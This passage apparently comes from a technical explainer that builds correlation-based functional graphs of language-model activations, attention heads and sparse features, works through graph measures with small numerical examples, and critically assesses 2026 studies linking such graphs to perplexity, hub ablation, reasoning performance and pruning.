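|---|---|---|
| Choose nodes | Regions of a brain atlas | Residual-stream coordinates, attention heads or sparse features |
| Record activity | Blood-oxygen signal of each region over time | Activations over tokens, sentences or questions |
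| Compute similarity | Usually the Pearson correlation of two regions' signals | Pearson correlation, or a measure suited to vectors or to on/off activity |
| Threshold | Keep the strongest correlations | The same |
| Measure the graph | Clustering, path length, communities | The same |
| Compare with a null model | Randomised graphs | Randomised graphs, ideally ones that respect the order of the layers |

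An fMRI scanner measures voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. Researchers usually average the voxels in each region of a brain atlas, so their graphs often have only a few hundred nodes. In a language model, researchers can record single activation values, whole attention heads or learned features, and this choice determines what an edge can mean.

The scanner produces a new image every second or two. In a model, the position in the text can take the place of time. But correlations don't depend on the order of the observations, so shuffling a scan's time points in the same way for every region would leave them unchanged. Researchers can therefore use any set of observations, including activations from separate questions.

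### Four units over five tokens

Suppose we record four units while a model processes five tokens.

| Unit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| n2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| n3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| n4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation of units $a$ and $b$, whose average activations are $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, is

$$r_{ab} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_t - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar b)^2}}$$

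Units n1 and n2 both average 3, and their deviations from that average are (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and (−1, −2, 1, 0, 2). The products of these deviations sum to 8, and each unit's squared deviations sum to 10, so the correlation is 8/10 = 0.8. Computing this correlation for every pair of units gives the connectivity matrix.

| | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| n2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.47 |
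| n3 | −1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| n4 | 0 | −0.47 | 0 | 1 |

We now have to decide which correlations count as edges. If we keep those of at least 0.7, the graph has a single edge, between n1 and n2. If we keep those with an absolute value of at least 0.7, n1, n2 and n3 form a triangle. Either way, n4 has no edges.

Dropping negative correlations leaves out the strongest association in the data, the correlation of −1 between n1 and n3. Taking absolute values hides the difference between units that rise together and units that move in opposite directions. For residual-stream coordinates, this difference may not mean much. In Qwen2.5, for example, flipping the sign of all the weights that write to or read from a coordinate would reverse its sign throughout the model without changing the outputs. If n3 were such a coordinate, its correlation with n1 would change from −1 to 1.

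Researchers can also fix the number of edges instead of the cut-off, for example by keeping the strongest 25 percent of pairs, which makes graphs of different models easier to compare. Another option is to keep each node's strongest neighbours. With one neighbour per node, n4 would get an edge to n2 despite their weak correlation, because n4 doesn't correlate with any other node.

*A Path Already Walked* recommends that researchers state how they treated signs and directions, how they chose the threshold, and what they did about pairs of nodes with no path between them. Without this information, a claim about the graph's structure may mainly describe the preprocessing.

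### Hidden-state coordinates across tokens

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, apply the same formula to texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens. They record the hidden state (the residual stream after a given layer) at every token. If the hidden state has 768 coordinates and the text has 500 tokens, this gives a table of 768 rows and 500 columns. They correlate every pair of rows to get one graph per text for each layer they study. They use about 10,000 texts for each model family.

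The rows are coordinates of the hidden state, not MLP neurons, although Zheng and colleagues call them "neurons". Each layer of GPT-2 small has 768 of these coordinates and 3,072 MLP neurons. The distinction affects how to interpret the paper's findings about "hub neurons", because an MLP neuron computes its activation from its input, whereas a coordinate of the hidden state is a running total to which every earlier head and MLP can add.

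The size of the correlation matrix grows with the square of the number of nodes. A matrix for 768 nodes has about 0.6 million entries, and one for the 5,120 coordinates of a layer in Qwen2.5-14B has about 26 million. Each matrix contains every pair twice, along with each unit's correlation with itself, so the numbers of distinct pairs are about 0.3 million and 13 million. An fMRI graph with 400 regions has fewer than 80,000 pairs.

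At four bytes per entry, one of the larger matrices takes up about 105 megabytes, so 10,000 of them would take up about a terabyte. A single graph covering all 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B would have 245,760 nodes and a matrix of about 60 billion entries. Zheng and colleagues therefore build a separate graph for each layer, and for the larger models they study only one middle layer and drop the weaker correlations. In one test they kept just 1 percent of the edges. Dropping weak correlations reduces the computation needed for later analysis, but one still has to calculate the correlations to know which are weak.

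### Attention heads across questions

A brain region or a coordinate has one number per observation, but an attention head produces vectors, so researchers need a way to correlate one set of vectors with another. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA).

They gave each model 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a test of abstract reasoning that requires the model to work out a hidden rule. They recorded each head's query at every token of the model's answer, then averaged these queries. Each head has a table with 400 rows, one per question, and a column for each number in its query.

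SVCCA compares two such tables as follows.

1. Subtract each column's average, so that only the variation across questions remains.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each head's queries vary most. Keep enough of them to account for a large share of the variance, here at least 99 percent, and discard the rest as probable noise.
3. Find the weighted sum of one head's remaining directions and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly across the questions. This is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. Repeat with new weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the head with fewer directions has none left.
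4. Average the $p$ canonical correlations:

$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{q=1}^{p}\rho_q$$

SVCCA has to search for weighted sums because two heads may encode the same information in different coordinates. For example, two heads might have queries of only two numbers each, recorded over five questions. The first head's numbers are n1 and n4 from the example above, and the second's are n4 and n3. Comparing them column by column gives two correlations of 0. But SVCCA matches n4 with n4 and n1 with the negative of n3, so both canonical correlations are 1.

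SVCCA ignores the sign of a correlation. When each activation is a single number, the canonical correlation is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, so SVCCA would produce the triangle in the four-unit example instead of the single edge.

Huang and colleagues change the last step. Instead of averaging, they apply the Fisher z-transform to each canonical correlation and add up the results:

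$$S_{ij} = \sum_{q=1}^{p}\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+\rho_q}{1-\rho_q}$$

Brain researchers use this transform to make correlations easier to compare statistically. Here it is used to give strong correlations extra weight. The transform is infinite at a correlation of 1, so the correlations are capped just below 1. Some invented values show the effect.

| Canonical correlations | Average | Sum after the transform |
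|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.12 |
| Ten correlations of 0.3 | 0.30 | 3.10 |

The sum also rises with the number of directions, as the last row shows, so two heads whose queries vary in many directions can score higher than two heads that match closely in a few. Because the method picks the weights that maximise each correlation, even unrelated heads will have some positive correlations in a sample of 400 questions, and these also raise the sum.

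Finally, they rank all pairs of heads and keep the top 25 percent as edges. They tried several densities and chose this one because it allowed consistent comparisons across model families. Pythia-6.9B, one of the models they tested, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its graph has 1,024 nodes and 130,944 edges, out of 523,776 possible pairs.

An edge in this graph means that two heads' queries vary together from question to question. The query affects where a head attends, but the information the head moves depends on its values, so two linked heads may add different things to the residual stream. Averaging over the answer also removes variation within it, the kind that Zheng and colleagues measure within a text.

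### Sparse features that are active together

Sparse features are inactive on most tokens, so researchers often record only whether a feature is active. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, do this for the sentences of a biology textbook. They count a feature as present in a sentence if its highest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that feature. If $C_{ab}$ is the number of sentences that contain both features, and $C_{aa}$ and $C_{bb}$ are the numbers that contain each one, the strength of the edge is the Jaccard similarity:

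$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}}$$

The similarity between two features is the number of sentences with both features divided by the number with at least one. If one feature is present in 40 sentences, the other in 50, and both in 30, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. The strongest neighbours of each feature are then kept.

Winnicki and colleagues also build graphs for paragraphs, subchapters and chapters, counting a feature as present if it occurs in any sentence of the unit. Two features can therefore be neighbours in the chapter graph even if they never occur in the same sentence. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues use blocks of 256 tokens from 50,000 documents, and count a feature as active if its activation exceeds 1.

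Li and colleagues tried five measures of co-occurrence. The table shows the value of each measure, using its standard definition, for two features in a set of 1,000 sentences. One feature occurs in 40 of the sentences and the other in 50.

| Measure | Definition | Both present in 30 sentences | Never present together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | Sentences with both or neither, divided by all sentences | 0.97 | 0.91 |
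| Jaccard | Sentences with both, divided by sentences with at least one | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dice | Twice the sentences with both, divided by the sum of the two features' counts | 0.67 | 0 |
| Overlap | Sentences with both, divided by the rarer feature's count | 0.75 | 0 |
| Phi | Pearson correlation with presence coded as 1 and absence as 0 | 0.66 | −0.05 |

Simple matching works poorly for rare features because it gives two of them a high score even if they never occur together. The overlap measure can also be misleading, because it gives a rare feature and a very common one the maximum score if the rare one occurs only where the common one does. Li and colleagues found that groups based on phi corresponded best to the features' directions in activation space.

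A graph can also keep the strength of the activations. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) build a graph for a single prompt, such as one that gives three countries with their capitals and asks for the capital of a fourth. Their autoencoders have 16,384 features per layer, so two adjacent layers have about 268 million possible feature pairs. To reduce this number, they keep only features among the five most active in their layer on at least one token. A prompt of 30 tokens then leaves at most 150 features per layer and 22,500 pairs between adjacent layers.

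Deng and colleagues draw an edge from a feature to one in the next layer if their activations have a Pearson correlation above 0.9. They then remove features that are active on more than 1 percent of tokens in a large body of text, because these tend to be too general to interpret. The remaining graph consists of separate groups of connected features, which they then ablate and amplify.

Correlation is symmetric, so the edges get their direction from the order of the layers. Correlations from a single short prompt need care, because two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1, however different they are otherwise. The graph may therefore link features merely because they respond to the same word.

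Researchers can also link features within a layer. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin build such graphs from 16,384 transcoder features per layer, recorded across a million tokens.

All these graphs depend on which features the researcher includes as nodes. Winnicki and colleagues remove general-purpose features before building their graph, partly by comparing activity on the biology textbook with activity on world history and geology textbooks. Otherwise, features for punctuation and formatting would shape much of the graph.

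### Degree, clustering and path length

Researchers can describe the graph with a few standard measures. For a richer example, we lower the cut-off for the four units to an absolute value of 0.4, so that the graph has a triangle of n1, n2 and n3 and an edge between n2 and n4.

Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 if they don't. A node's degree is its number of edges:

$$k_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$$

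Here n2 has degree 3, n1 and n3 have degree 2, and n4 has degree 1, so n2 is the closest thing to a hub. If the edges have weights, researchers can instead add up the weights of a node's edges to get its strength. In a graph that keeps every correlation, all nodes have the same degree, and only their strengths differ.

The clustering coefficient measures how many of a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. If $e_i$ is the number of edges among the neighbours of node $i$, then

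$$C_i = \frac{2e_i}{k_i(k_i - 1)}$$

The two neighbours of n1 share an edge, so n1 has a coefficient of 1. The same is true of n3. Of the three possible edges among the neighbours of n2, only one exists, so n2 has a coefficient of 1/3. By convention, a node with fewer than two neighbours has a coefficient of 0. The graph's average coefficient, $C$, is about 0.58.

The distance $d_{ij}$ between two nodes is the smallest number of edges one has to cross to get from one to the other. In a graph of $n$ nodes, the average path length is

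$$L = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}$$

Four of the six pairs in the example are one step apart and the other two are two steps apart, so $L$ is 8/6, or about 1.33. Global efficiency averages the inverse distances instead:

$$E = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

Efficiency here is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.83. It is 1 if every pair of nodes shares an edge, and it falls as distances grow.

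The two measures differ most when the graph has separate parts. At the earlier cut-off of 0.7, no path leads to n4, so its distance from the other nodes is infinite and the average path length has no finite value. These pairs contribute 0 to efficiency, which is 3/6 = 0.5. Efficiency is the more convenient measure because thresholding often isolates some nodes.

A path in a functional graph is only a chain of correlations, so a short path doesn't guarantee that the two units at its ends vary together. In the example, n1 and n4 are two steps apart although their correlation is 0. Researchers often describe short paths as a sign of efficient communication, which makes sense when the edges are physical connections rather than correlations.

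### Communities and the nodes between them

A community is a group of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. Modularity measures how well a proposed division into communities fits the graph. With $m$ edges in total and $c_i$ the community of node $i$, it is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij} - \gamma\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

The term $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if the two nodes belong to the same community and 0 otherwise. The resolution $\gamma$ is normally 1, and higher values favour smaller communities. When $\gamma = 1$, $Q$ is the share of edges that fall within communities minus the share expected if the edges were random but every node kept its degree.

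The four-unit graph is too small to divide usefully, so this example uses six nodes that form two triangles joined by one edge. If each triangle is a community, six of the seven edges, or 86 percent, fall within communities. The expected share is 50 percent, so $Q$ is about 0.36. Treating all six nodes as one community gives a $Q$ of 0.

A large graph has too many possible divisions to try them all, so Huang and colleagues use the Louvain method. It moves nodes between communities as long as this raises modularity, then merges each community into a single node and repeats.

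The participation coefficient describes how a node's edges spread over the communities. If $k_{ic}$ is the number of edges from node $i$ to community $c$, then

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_c \left(\frac{k_{ic}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

A node whose edges all lead to one community scores 0, and a node whose edges are spread evenly over four communities scores 0.75. In the two triangles, the two nodes connected by the edge between the triangles each have two edges to their own community and one to the other, so each scores 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or about 0.44. The other four nodes score 0.

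Huang and colleagues use a weighted version, which they call the "bridge score". They pair it with a "core score", the share of a head's total edge weight that stays within its own community. The core score would be 2/3 for the nodes at the ends of the joining edge. The two scores usually move in opposite directions, but a head with nearly all its edges to one other community scores low on both.

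### Null models and the small-world index

Clustering and path length depend heavily on how many edges the graph has and, unlike modularity, don't include a comparison with chance. A graph that keeps half of all possible edges will have many triangles even if the edges are random. Researchers therefore compare both measures with their averages over many randomised graphs.

A common way to randomise a graph is to swap edges, which means replacing two edges, say a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b. Every node keeps its degree, but the pattern of connections changes. In the graph of two triangles, suppose we remove the edge opposite the joining edge in each triangle and connect the four freed endpoints with two edges between the triangles. The new graph has no triangles, so the average clustering coefficient falls from 0.78 to 0, while the average path length falls only from 1.8 to about 1.67.

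A small-world graph has much more clustering than its randomised versions but paths that are almost as short. Researchers combine the two comparisons in an index, of which there are two common forms:

$$\sigma = \frac{C/C_{rand}}{L/L_{rand}} \qquad\qquad SWI = \frac{C}{C_{rand}}\cdot\frac{E}{E_{rand}}$$

The subscript marks an average over the randomised graphs. Suppose a graph has a clustering coefficient of 0.6 against 0.3 for the randomised graphs, a path length of 2.2 against 2.0, and an efficiency of 0.54 against 0.60. Then $\sigma$ is 2/1.1, or about 1.82, and $SWI$ is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. A value above 1 means the gain in clustering outweighs any increase in path length or loss of efficiency. *A Path Already Walked* gives $\sigma$ for graphs in which every node can be reached, while Huang and colleagues use $SWI$, which also works if some nodes are isolated.

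Swapping edges freely preserves each node's degree but ignores its layer. Heads in the same layer receive the same residual stream, so they might well correlate more with one another than with heads in other layers, and this alone could produce clusters. *A Path Already Walked* therefore recommends null models that preserve the order of the layers as well as the density and the degrees. For a graph of attention heads, one could allow a swap only if it leaves the number of edges between each pair of layers unchanged. Any clustering beyond what this null model produces would have to come from something other than the division into layers.

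## Do functional graphs predict how well a model performs?

Two groups reported in 2026 that functional graphs predict how well a model performs. Zheng and colleagues predicted how well a model handles a particular text from the correlations between its residual-stream coordinates. Huang and colleagues compared whole models and found that those whose attention heads form a more small-world graph do better on a reasoning test. Both groups then removed parts of the models to check whether the graph's structure matters.

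### Predicting perplexity from correlations

Zheng and colleagues paired each text's correlation matrix with the model's perplexity on that text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. They dropped the 1 percent of texts with the highest perplexity and the 1 percent with the lowest, then rescaled the remaining perplexities to run from 0 to 1. They trained probes to predict perplexity from the matrices, using 80 percent of the texts for training and the rest for testing. A linear probe computes a learned weighted sum of the matrix's entries, while an MLP probe has an extra layer of 32 units. For comparison, they also trained both kinds of probe on activations.

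The table shows R², the share of the variation in perplexity that the predictions account for.

| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, MLP | Correlations, linear | Correlations, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Middle layers gave the best predictions. Removing the weakest 90 percent of edges made little difference, and R² was still above 0.6 with only 1 percent of the edges left. The method also worked on sparse graphs of six larger models with up to 14 billion parameters, where the highest R² was over 0.91.

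The probes were tested on texts they hadn't seen, so the relationship between correlations and perplexity is real. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the correlations contain much richer information than the activations, but this conclusion depends on whether the comparison between the two is fair.

### Is the comparison fair?

For GPT-2 small, one activation vector has 768 numbers, while the matrix has about 295,000 distinct correlations. Even a graph that keeps only 1 percent of the edges has about 2,900, and which edges remain also gives information about the text.

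The matrix also summarises the whole text, as perplexity does. An activation vector from one token can't do this, and an average over tokens loses how much each coordinate varied. A better baseline would apply a small probe at every token and average its outputs. The probe would have to be non-linear, because averaging a linear probe's outputs gives the same result as applying it to the average activation. If this baseline also reached 0.9, the matrix's advantage would come from using the whole text, not from the correlations between coordinates. A probe on each coordinate's mean and standard deviation would be an even simpler check.

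The advantage was smaller on two other tasks, where the baseline did use average activations. The probes predicted the release year of artworks and the coordinates of places from texts about them. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best R² rose from 0.46 to 0.55 for artworks and from 0.64 to 0.71 for places.

Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model. Any decent model will have lower perplexity on a repetitive legal notice than on a poem, so a probe could predict perplexity well just by recognising the kind of text. Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the graphs contain enough information for this. They trained probes to recognise when graphs from two models came from the same text. For pairs of models from different families, the probes scored between 87 and 92, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. One could test this explanation by predicting GPT-2's perplexity from Pythia's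 graphs. If that worked as well as using GPT-2's own graphs, the graphs would mostly be measuring how difficult the text is.

Text length may contribute too. Some texts were up to four times as long as others, and correlations computed from fewer tokens are noisier, so text length can be roughly inferred from the matrix. Language models also usually predict later tokens better because more context precedes them. A probe given only the length would show how much this matters.

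### Detecting false answers

Zheng and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They made 5,918 samples by pairing the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with true and false answers. Probes on the correlation matrix classified the answers more accurately than several activation-based methods, by up to 9.73 percent.

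However, the models only read these answers and didn't write them, so the experiment tests whether the graph can be used to distinguish true text from false text. One of the three models, GPT-2 small, probably couldn't answer many of the questions correctly. True and false answers may also differ in wording, so a classifier that sees only the text would be a useful control.

As further evidence, they calculated an index for each question: the average similarity among graphs for true answers, plus the average similarity among graphs for false answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. The index was positive for over 80 percent of questions. But the formula as written also compares each graph with itself. Since a graph's correlation with itself is always 1, the index would tend to be positive even if whether an answer was true or false had no effect on its graph.

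The graph also contains information about a question's subject. A linear probe on the graph's correlations was, on average, 9.39 percent better than a probe on activations at identifying which of ten academic subjects a question belonged to. Yet the average graphs for the ten subjects all correlated above 0.9 with one another, so most of the graph's structure hardly changes with the subject.

### Removing the hubs

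Human brains have a core pattern of functional connections that largely persists across tasks. This inspired Zheng and colleagues to look for hubs that a language model always has. They averaged the graphs of two Qwen2.5 models over many texts and picked the 50 nodes with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every individual graph.

They then zeroed 1 percent of the nodes in a middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 models, at every token, and measured their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Zeroing random nodes lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent, while zeroing the strongest hubs lowered it by 45.4 percent in the smallest model and 69.8 percent in the largest.

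It matters whether these figures are percentages of the original score or percentage points. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the models' MMLU scores, so we can calculate the score that would remain in each case.

| Model | Published score | Reported drop | Score left if the drop is relative | Score left if the drop is in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 47.5 | 45.4% | 25.9 | 2.1 |
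| 1.5B | 60.9 | 57.5% | 25.9 | 3.4 |
| 3B | 65.6 | 61.6% | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| 7B | 74.2 | 66.6% | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| 14B | 79.7 | 69.8% | 24.1 | 9.9 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25 percent. The drops are therefore almost certainly relative, and every model ended up at chance. Larger models' scores fell further only because they started higher, so the larger drops are not evidence that these models depend more on their hubs.

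The damage is still remarkable, since 1 percent of the 0.5B model's 896 coordinates is only about 9. But a model that scores at chance may have lost the ability to process text at all, so the result doesn't show what the hubs do.

### Are the hubs just outlier dimensions?

Researchers already knew of a few residual-stream coordinates that models can't do without. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that LLaMA2-7B has enormous activations in just two coordinates. They occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and the largest is about 10,000 times the median. Zeroing these four activations in an early layer reduced the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, while zeroing four activations of ordinary size did not reduce it.

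Like these outliers, the hubs are a few coordinates that stand out regardless of the text, and the model collapses without them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models in the hub experiment. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), outliers stay in fixed coordinates through the middle layers, where Zheng and colleagues zeroed the hubs.

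A huge activation can also turn a coordinate into a hub. Suppose that a text has $T$ = 500 tokens, and that one coordinate has the value 8,000 at the first token and 0 at all others. A second coordinate varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, except that its value at the first token is $v$. The correlation between them is roughly

$$r = \frac{v}{\sqrt{T + v^2}}$$

The correlation is only 0.04 if $v$ is 1 but 0.67 if $v$ is 20, even though the coordinates have nothing in common after the first token. Two ordinary coordinates that both have the value 20 at the first token, but are otherwise unrelated, correlate at only 0.44. So if many coordinates have unusual values at the first token, the one with the massive activation will correlate most strongly with all of them, and this single token will make it a hub in every text.

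Massive activations probably can't account for all the hubs, because Sun and colleagues found them in only a few coordinates per model. They also found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that have moderately large values at most tokens, none of which had massive activations. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a similar pattern in GPT2-Medium, where the same coordinates are unusually large at every position and largest at the first. But being large at every token doesn't by itself make a coordinate a hub, since the Pearson correlation subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its spread.

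Zheng and colleagues also zeroed the 1 percent of nodes with the highest activation. This lowered accuracy by at least 20 percent, but by less than zeroing the hubs did, which counts against the idea that hubs matter only because their activations are large. For the 14B model, they report a difference of over 95.5 percent. If this means that zeroing the hubs caused nearly twice the drop, zeroing the most active nodes lowered accuracy by about 36 percent.

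But the test isn't decisive. Massive activations can be negative, and in LLaMA2-13B the two largest are, averaging about −1,278 and −788. A ranking by highest value would miss these coordinates, and Zheng and colleagues don't say whether they used that or absolute value. They also don't say how many nodes the two sets had in common.

Replacing the hubs with their averages instead of zeros would separate the two explanations better. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to their averages over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94 percent, almost exactly the original value. The model needs these activations as constants and doesn't use their small variations. The same test for the hubs would replace each hub's activation with its average at the same token position across many texts. If the hubs are also constants, MMLU scores should barely change. If the model relies on how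 the hubs vary together with other coordinates, accuracy should still drop sharply.

No study seems to have done this. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) found recurrent hubs in models that process images as well as text, and perturbing these hubs substantially changed the output. This suggests that hubs aren't limited to text-only models, but both explanations predict that.

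Another approach would be to look for hubs in a model without outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained with a different optimiser to avoid outliers. If that model's graphs had no stable hubs, the hubs in other models would probably be outliers.

Even then, the hubs would still matter. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models that were given a separate channel for the answer, to test whether massive activations are a by-product of the residual stream serving too many purposes. The models developed the same kind of outlier in the new channel, which suggests that it has a function. The open question is whether the correlations provide any information about these coordinates that the size of their activations doesn't.

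Zheng and colleagues also zeroed the 25 percent of nodes with the lowest degree in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and accuracy fell by 11.73 percent, to just over 51 percent. When they instead chose nodes with a version of Wanda, an established method for deciding which weights to prune, accuracy fell to 30 percent. Most of the damage may come from losing a few outliers, so it would help to compare these results with removing a random 25 percent of nodes that excludes the outliers.

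### Small-world graphs and reasoning

Huang and colleagues based their hypothesis on research finding that people who score higher on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, tend to have functional brain networks with more clustering and shorter paths. To look for a similar relationship in language models, they calculated the small-world index of each model's graph of attention heads, using 200 DRE-Bench questions about the attributes of objects (Level 1) and 200 about spatial rules (Level 2). They measured performance by each model's average loss per token on the correct answers, where lower is better.

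They first followed a single model, Pythia-6.9B, through its training.

| Training step | Level 1 loss | Level 1 index | Level 2 loss | Level 2 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 11,000 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 30,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 71,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 113,000 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
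| 143,000 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

Then they compared six finished models.

| Model | Level 1 loss | Level 1 index | Level 2 loss | Level 2 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 | 1.82 | 0.24 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 1.59 | 0.28 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.11 | 1.22 | 0.34 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | 1.19 | 0.34 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

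Before rounding, a higher index always goes with a lower loss in all four comparisons. This would be very unlikely if index and loss were unrelated, but training time and model size could explain the pattern.

Almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the loss. This includes the number of training steps, which puts the seven checkpoints in the same order as the index does. If the index tracked reasoning more closely than the step count does, it should rise most when the model improves most, but it doesn't. On Level 1, the loss fell from 0.43 to 0.23 between steps 30,000 and 65,000, while the index hardly moved. The index then rose from 0.83 to 0.98 between steps 71,000 and 113,000, when the loss barely improved. On Level 2, the model also improved most while the index rose only slightly.

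Ranking the six finished models by size gives the same order, except that the two models with eight billion parameters tie. A stronger test would compare models with the same size and amount of training, for instance ones trained on better and worse data.

The answers could also affect the graph. Huang and colleagues recorded each head while the model generated its own answer, and a weak model may well write repetitive or irrelevant text. Its heads might then correlate differently because they are processing different text. Recording every model on the same reference answers would remove this problem.

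The index's precision is also unclear. At step 4,000 on Level 1, it averaged 0.68 over three runs, with a reported standard deviation of 0.85. Either the measurements are extremely noisy or the deviations are in different units from the averages.

Finally, the term "small-world" is too strong for some of these graphs. Pythia-6.9B's graph was more small-world than its randomised versions (an index above 1) only at the last checkpoint. The index also mainly measures clustering here. A graph with a quarter of all possible edges can't have an efficiency above 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, because pairs of nodes without an edge are at least two steps apart. Randomised graphs probably come close to this limit, so efficiency can't raise the index much.

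### Which heads are important?

Huang and colleagues next asked whether important heads have a typical place in the graph. They estimated a head's importance by calculating how strongly the loss responds to scaling the head's output slightly. This is a linear estimate of the effect of removing the head, so it can fail in the same ways as attribution patching.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 89.3 percent of the heads in the top quarter by importance had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9 percent of the other heads. Important heads therefore tend to concentrate their connections in few communities. They were also more likely to have a core score above the median (49.4 versus 23.8 percent), meaning more of their connection weight stays within their own community.

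However, the core score figures together imply that only about 30 percent of all heads have a score above the median. About half should, unless many heads have exactly the median score.

The bridge scores may also be misleading, because Huang and colleagues' formula gives a head with no edges the maximum score of 1. If unimportant heads often have no edges, the difference may partly reflect whether a head has strong connections rather than how it distributes them. Repeating the comparison without isolated heads would test this.

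### What do the pruning experiments validate?

If heads with low bridge scores and high core scores support reasoning, protecting them should limit the damage from pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. Huang and colleagues ranked the heads by each score and combined the rankings so that heads with high bridge scores and low core scores lose the most weights. They also averaged the combined rankings over the heads in each layer to decide how much to prune the whole layer, including its MLP.

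They combined their method with two existing ones for choosing which individual weights to remove. Wanda removes weights whose product with their input activation is small, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. They compared their method with pruning all layers equally and with two other ways of deciding how much to prune each layer. FARMS uses statistical properties of each layer's weights, and ATP prunes later layers more.

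The new method gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text for all six models, with either 50 or 70 percent of the weights removed. The layer scores and head scores were also tested separately on Qwen3-8B with 70 percent of the weights removed.

| How the cuts were distributed | Perplexity with Wanda | Perplexity with SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 71.1 | 30.1 |
| FARMS | 65.5 | 25.1 |
| ATP | 57.3 | 28.9 |
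| Head scores only | 97.6 | 40.1 |
| Layer scores only | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| Both | 52.6 | 20.1 |

Using the head and layer scores together worked best, so they are useful for pruning. But the hypothesis is about heads, and the head scores alone did worse than pruning everything equally. The head scores seem to help only once the layer scores have set how much to prune from each layer.

Pruning with both scores also preserved the small-world index better. In Qwen3-8B with half the weights removed, the index was 0.92, compared with 0.65 for SparseGPT alone. This doesn't show that small-world structure protects performance, because a method that keeps the model's activations closer to their original values will tend to preserve both the graph and the perplexity, even if neither affects the other. In the same test, distributing the cuts by head scores alone increased the index to 0.86, but with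 70 percent of the weights removed it raised perplexity more than equal cuts did. Huang and colleagues didn't report the index at 70 percent, so these two results are not directly comparable.

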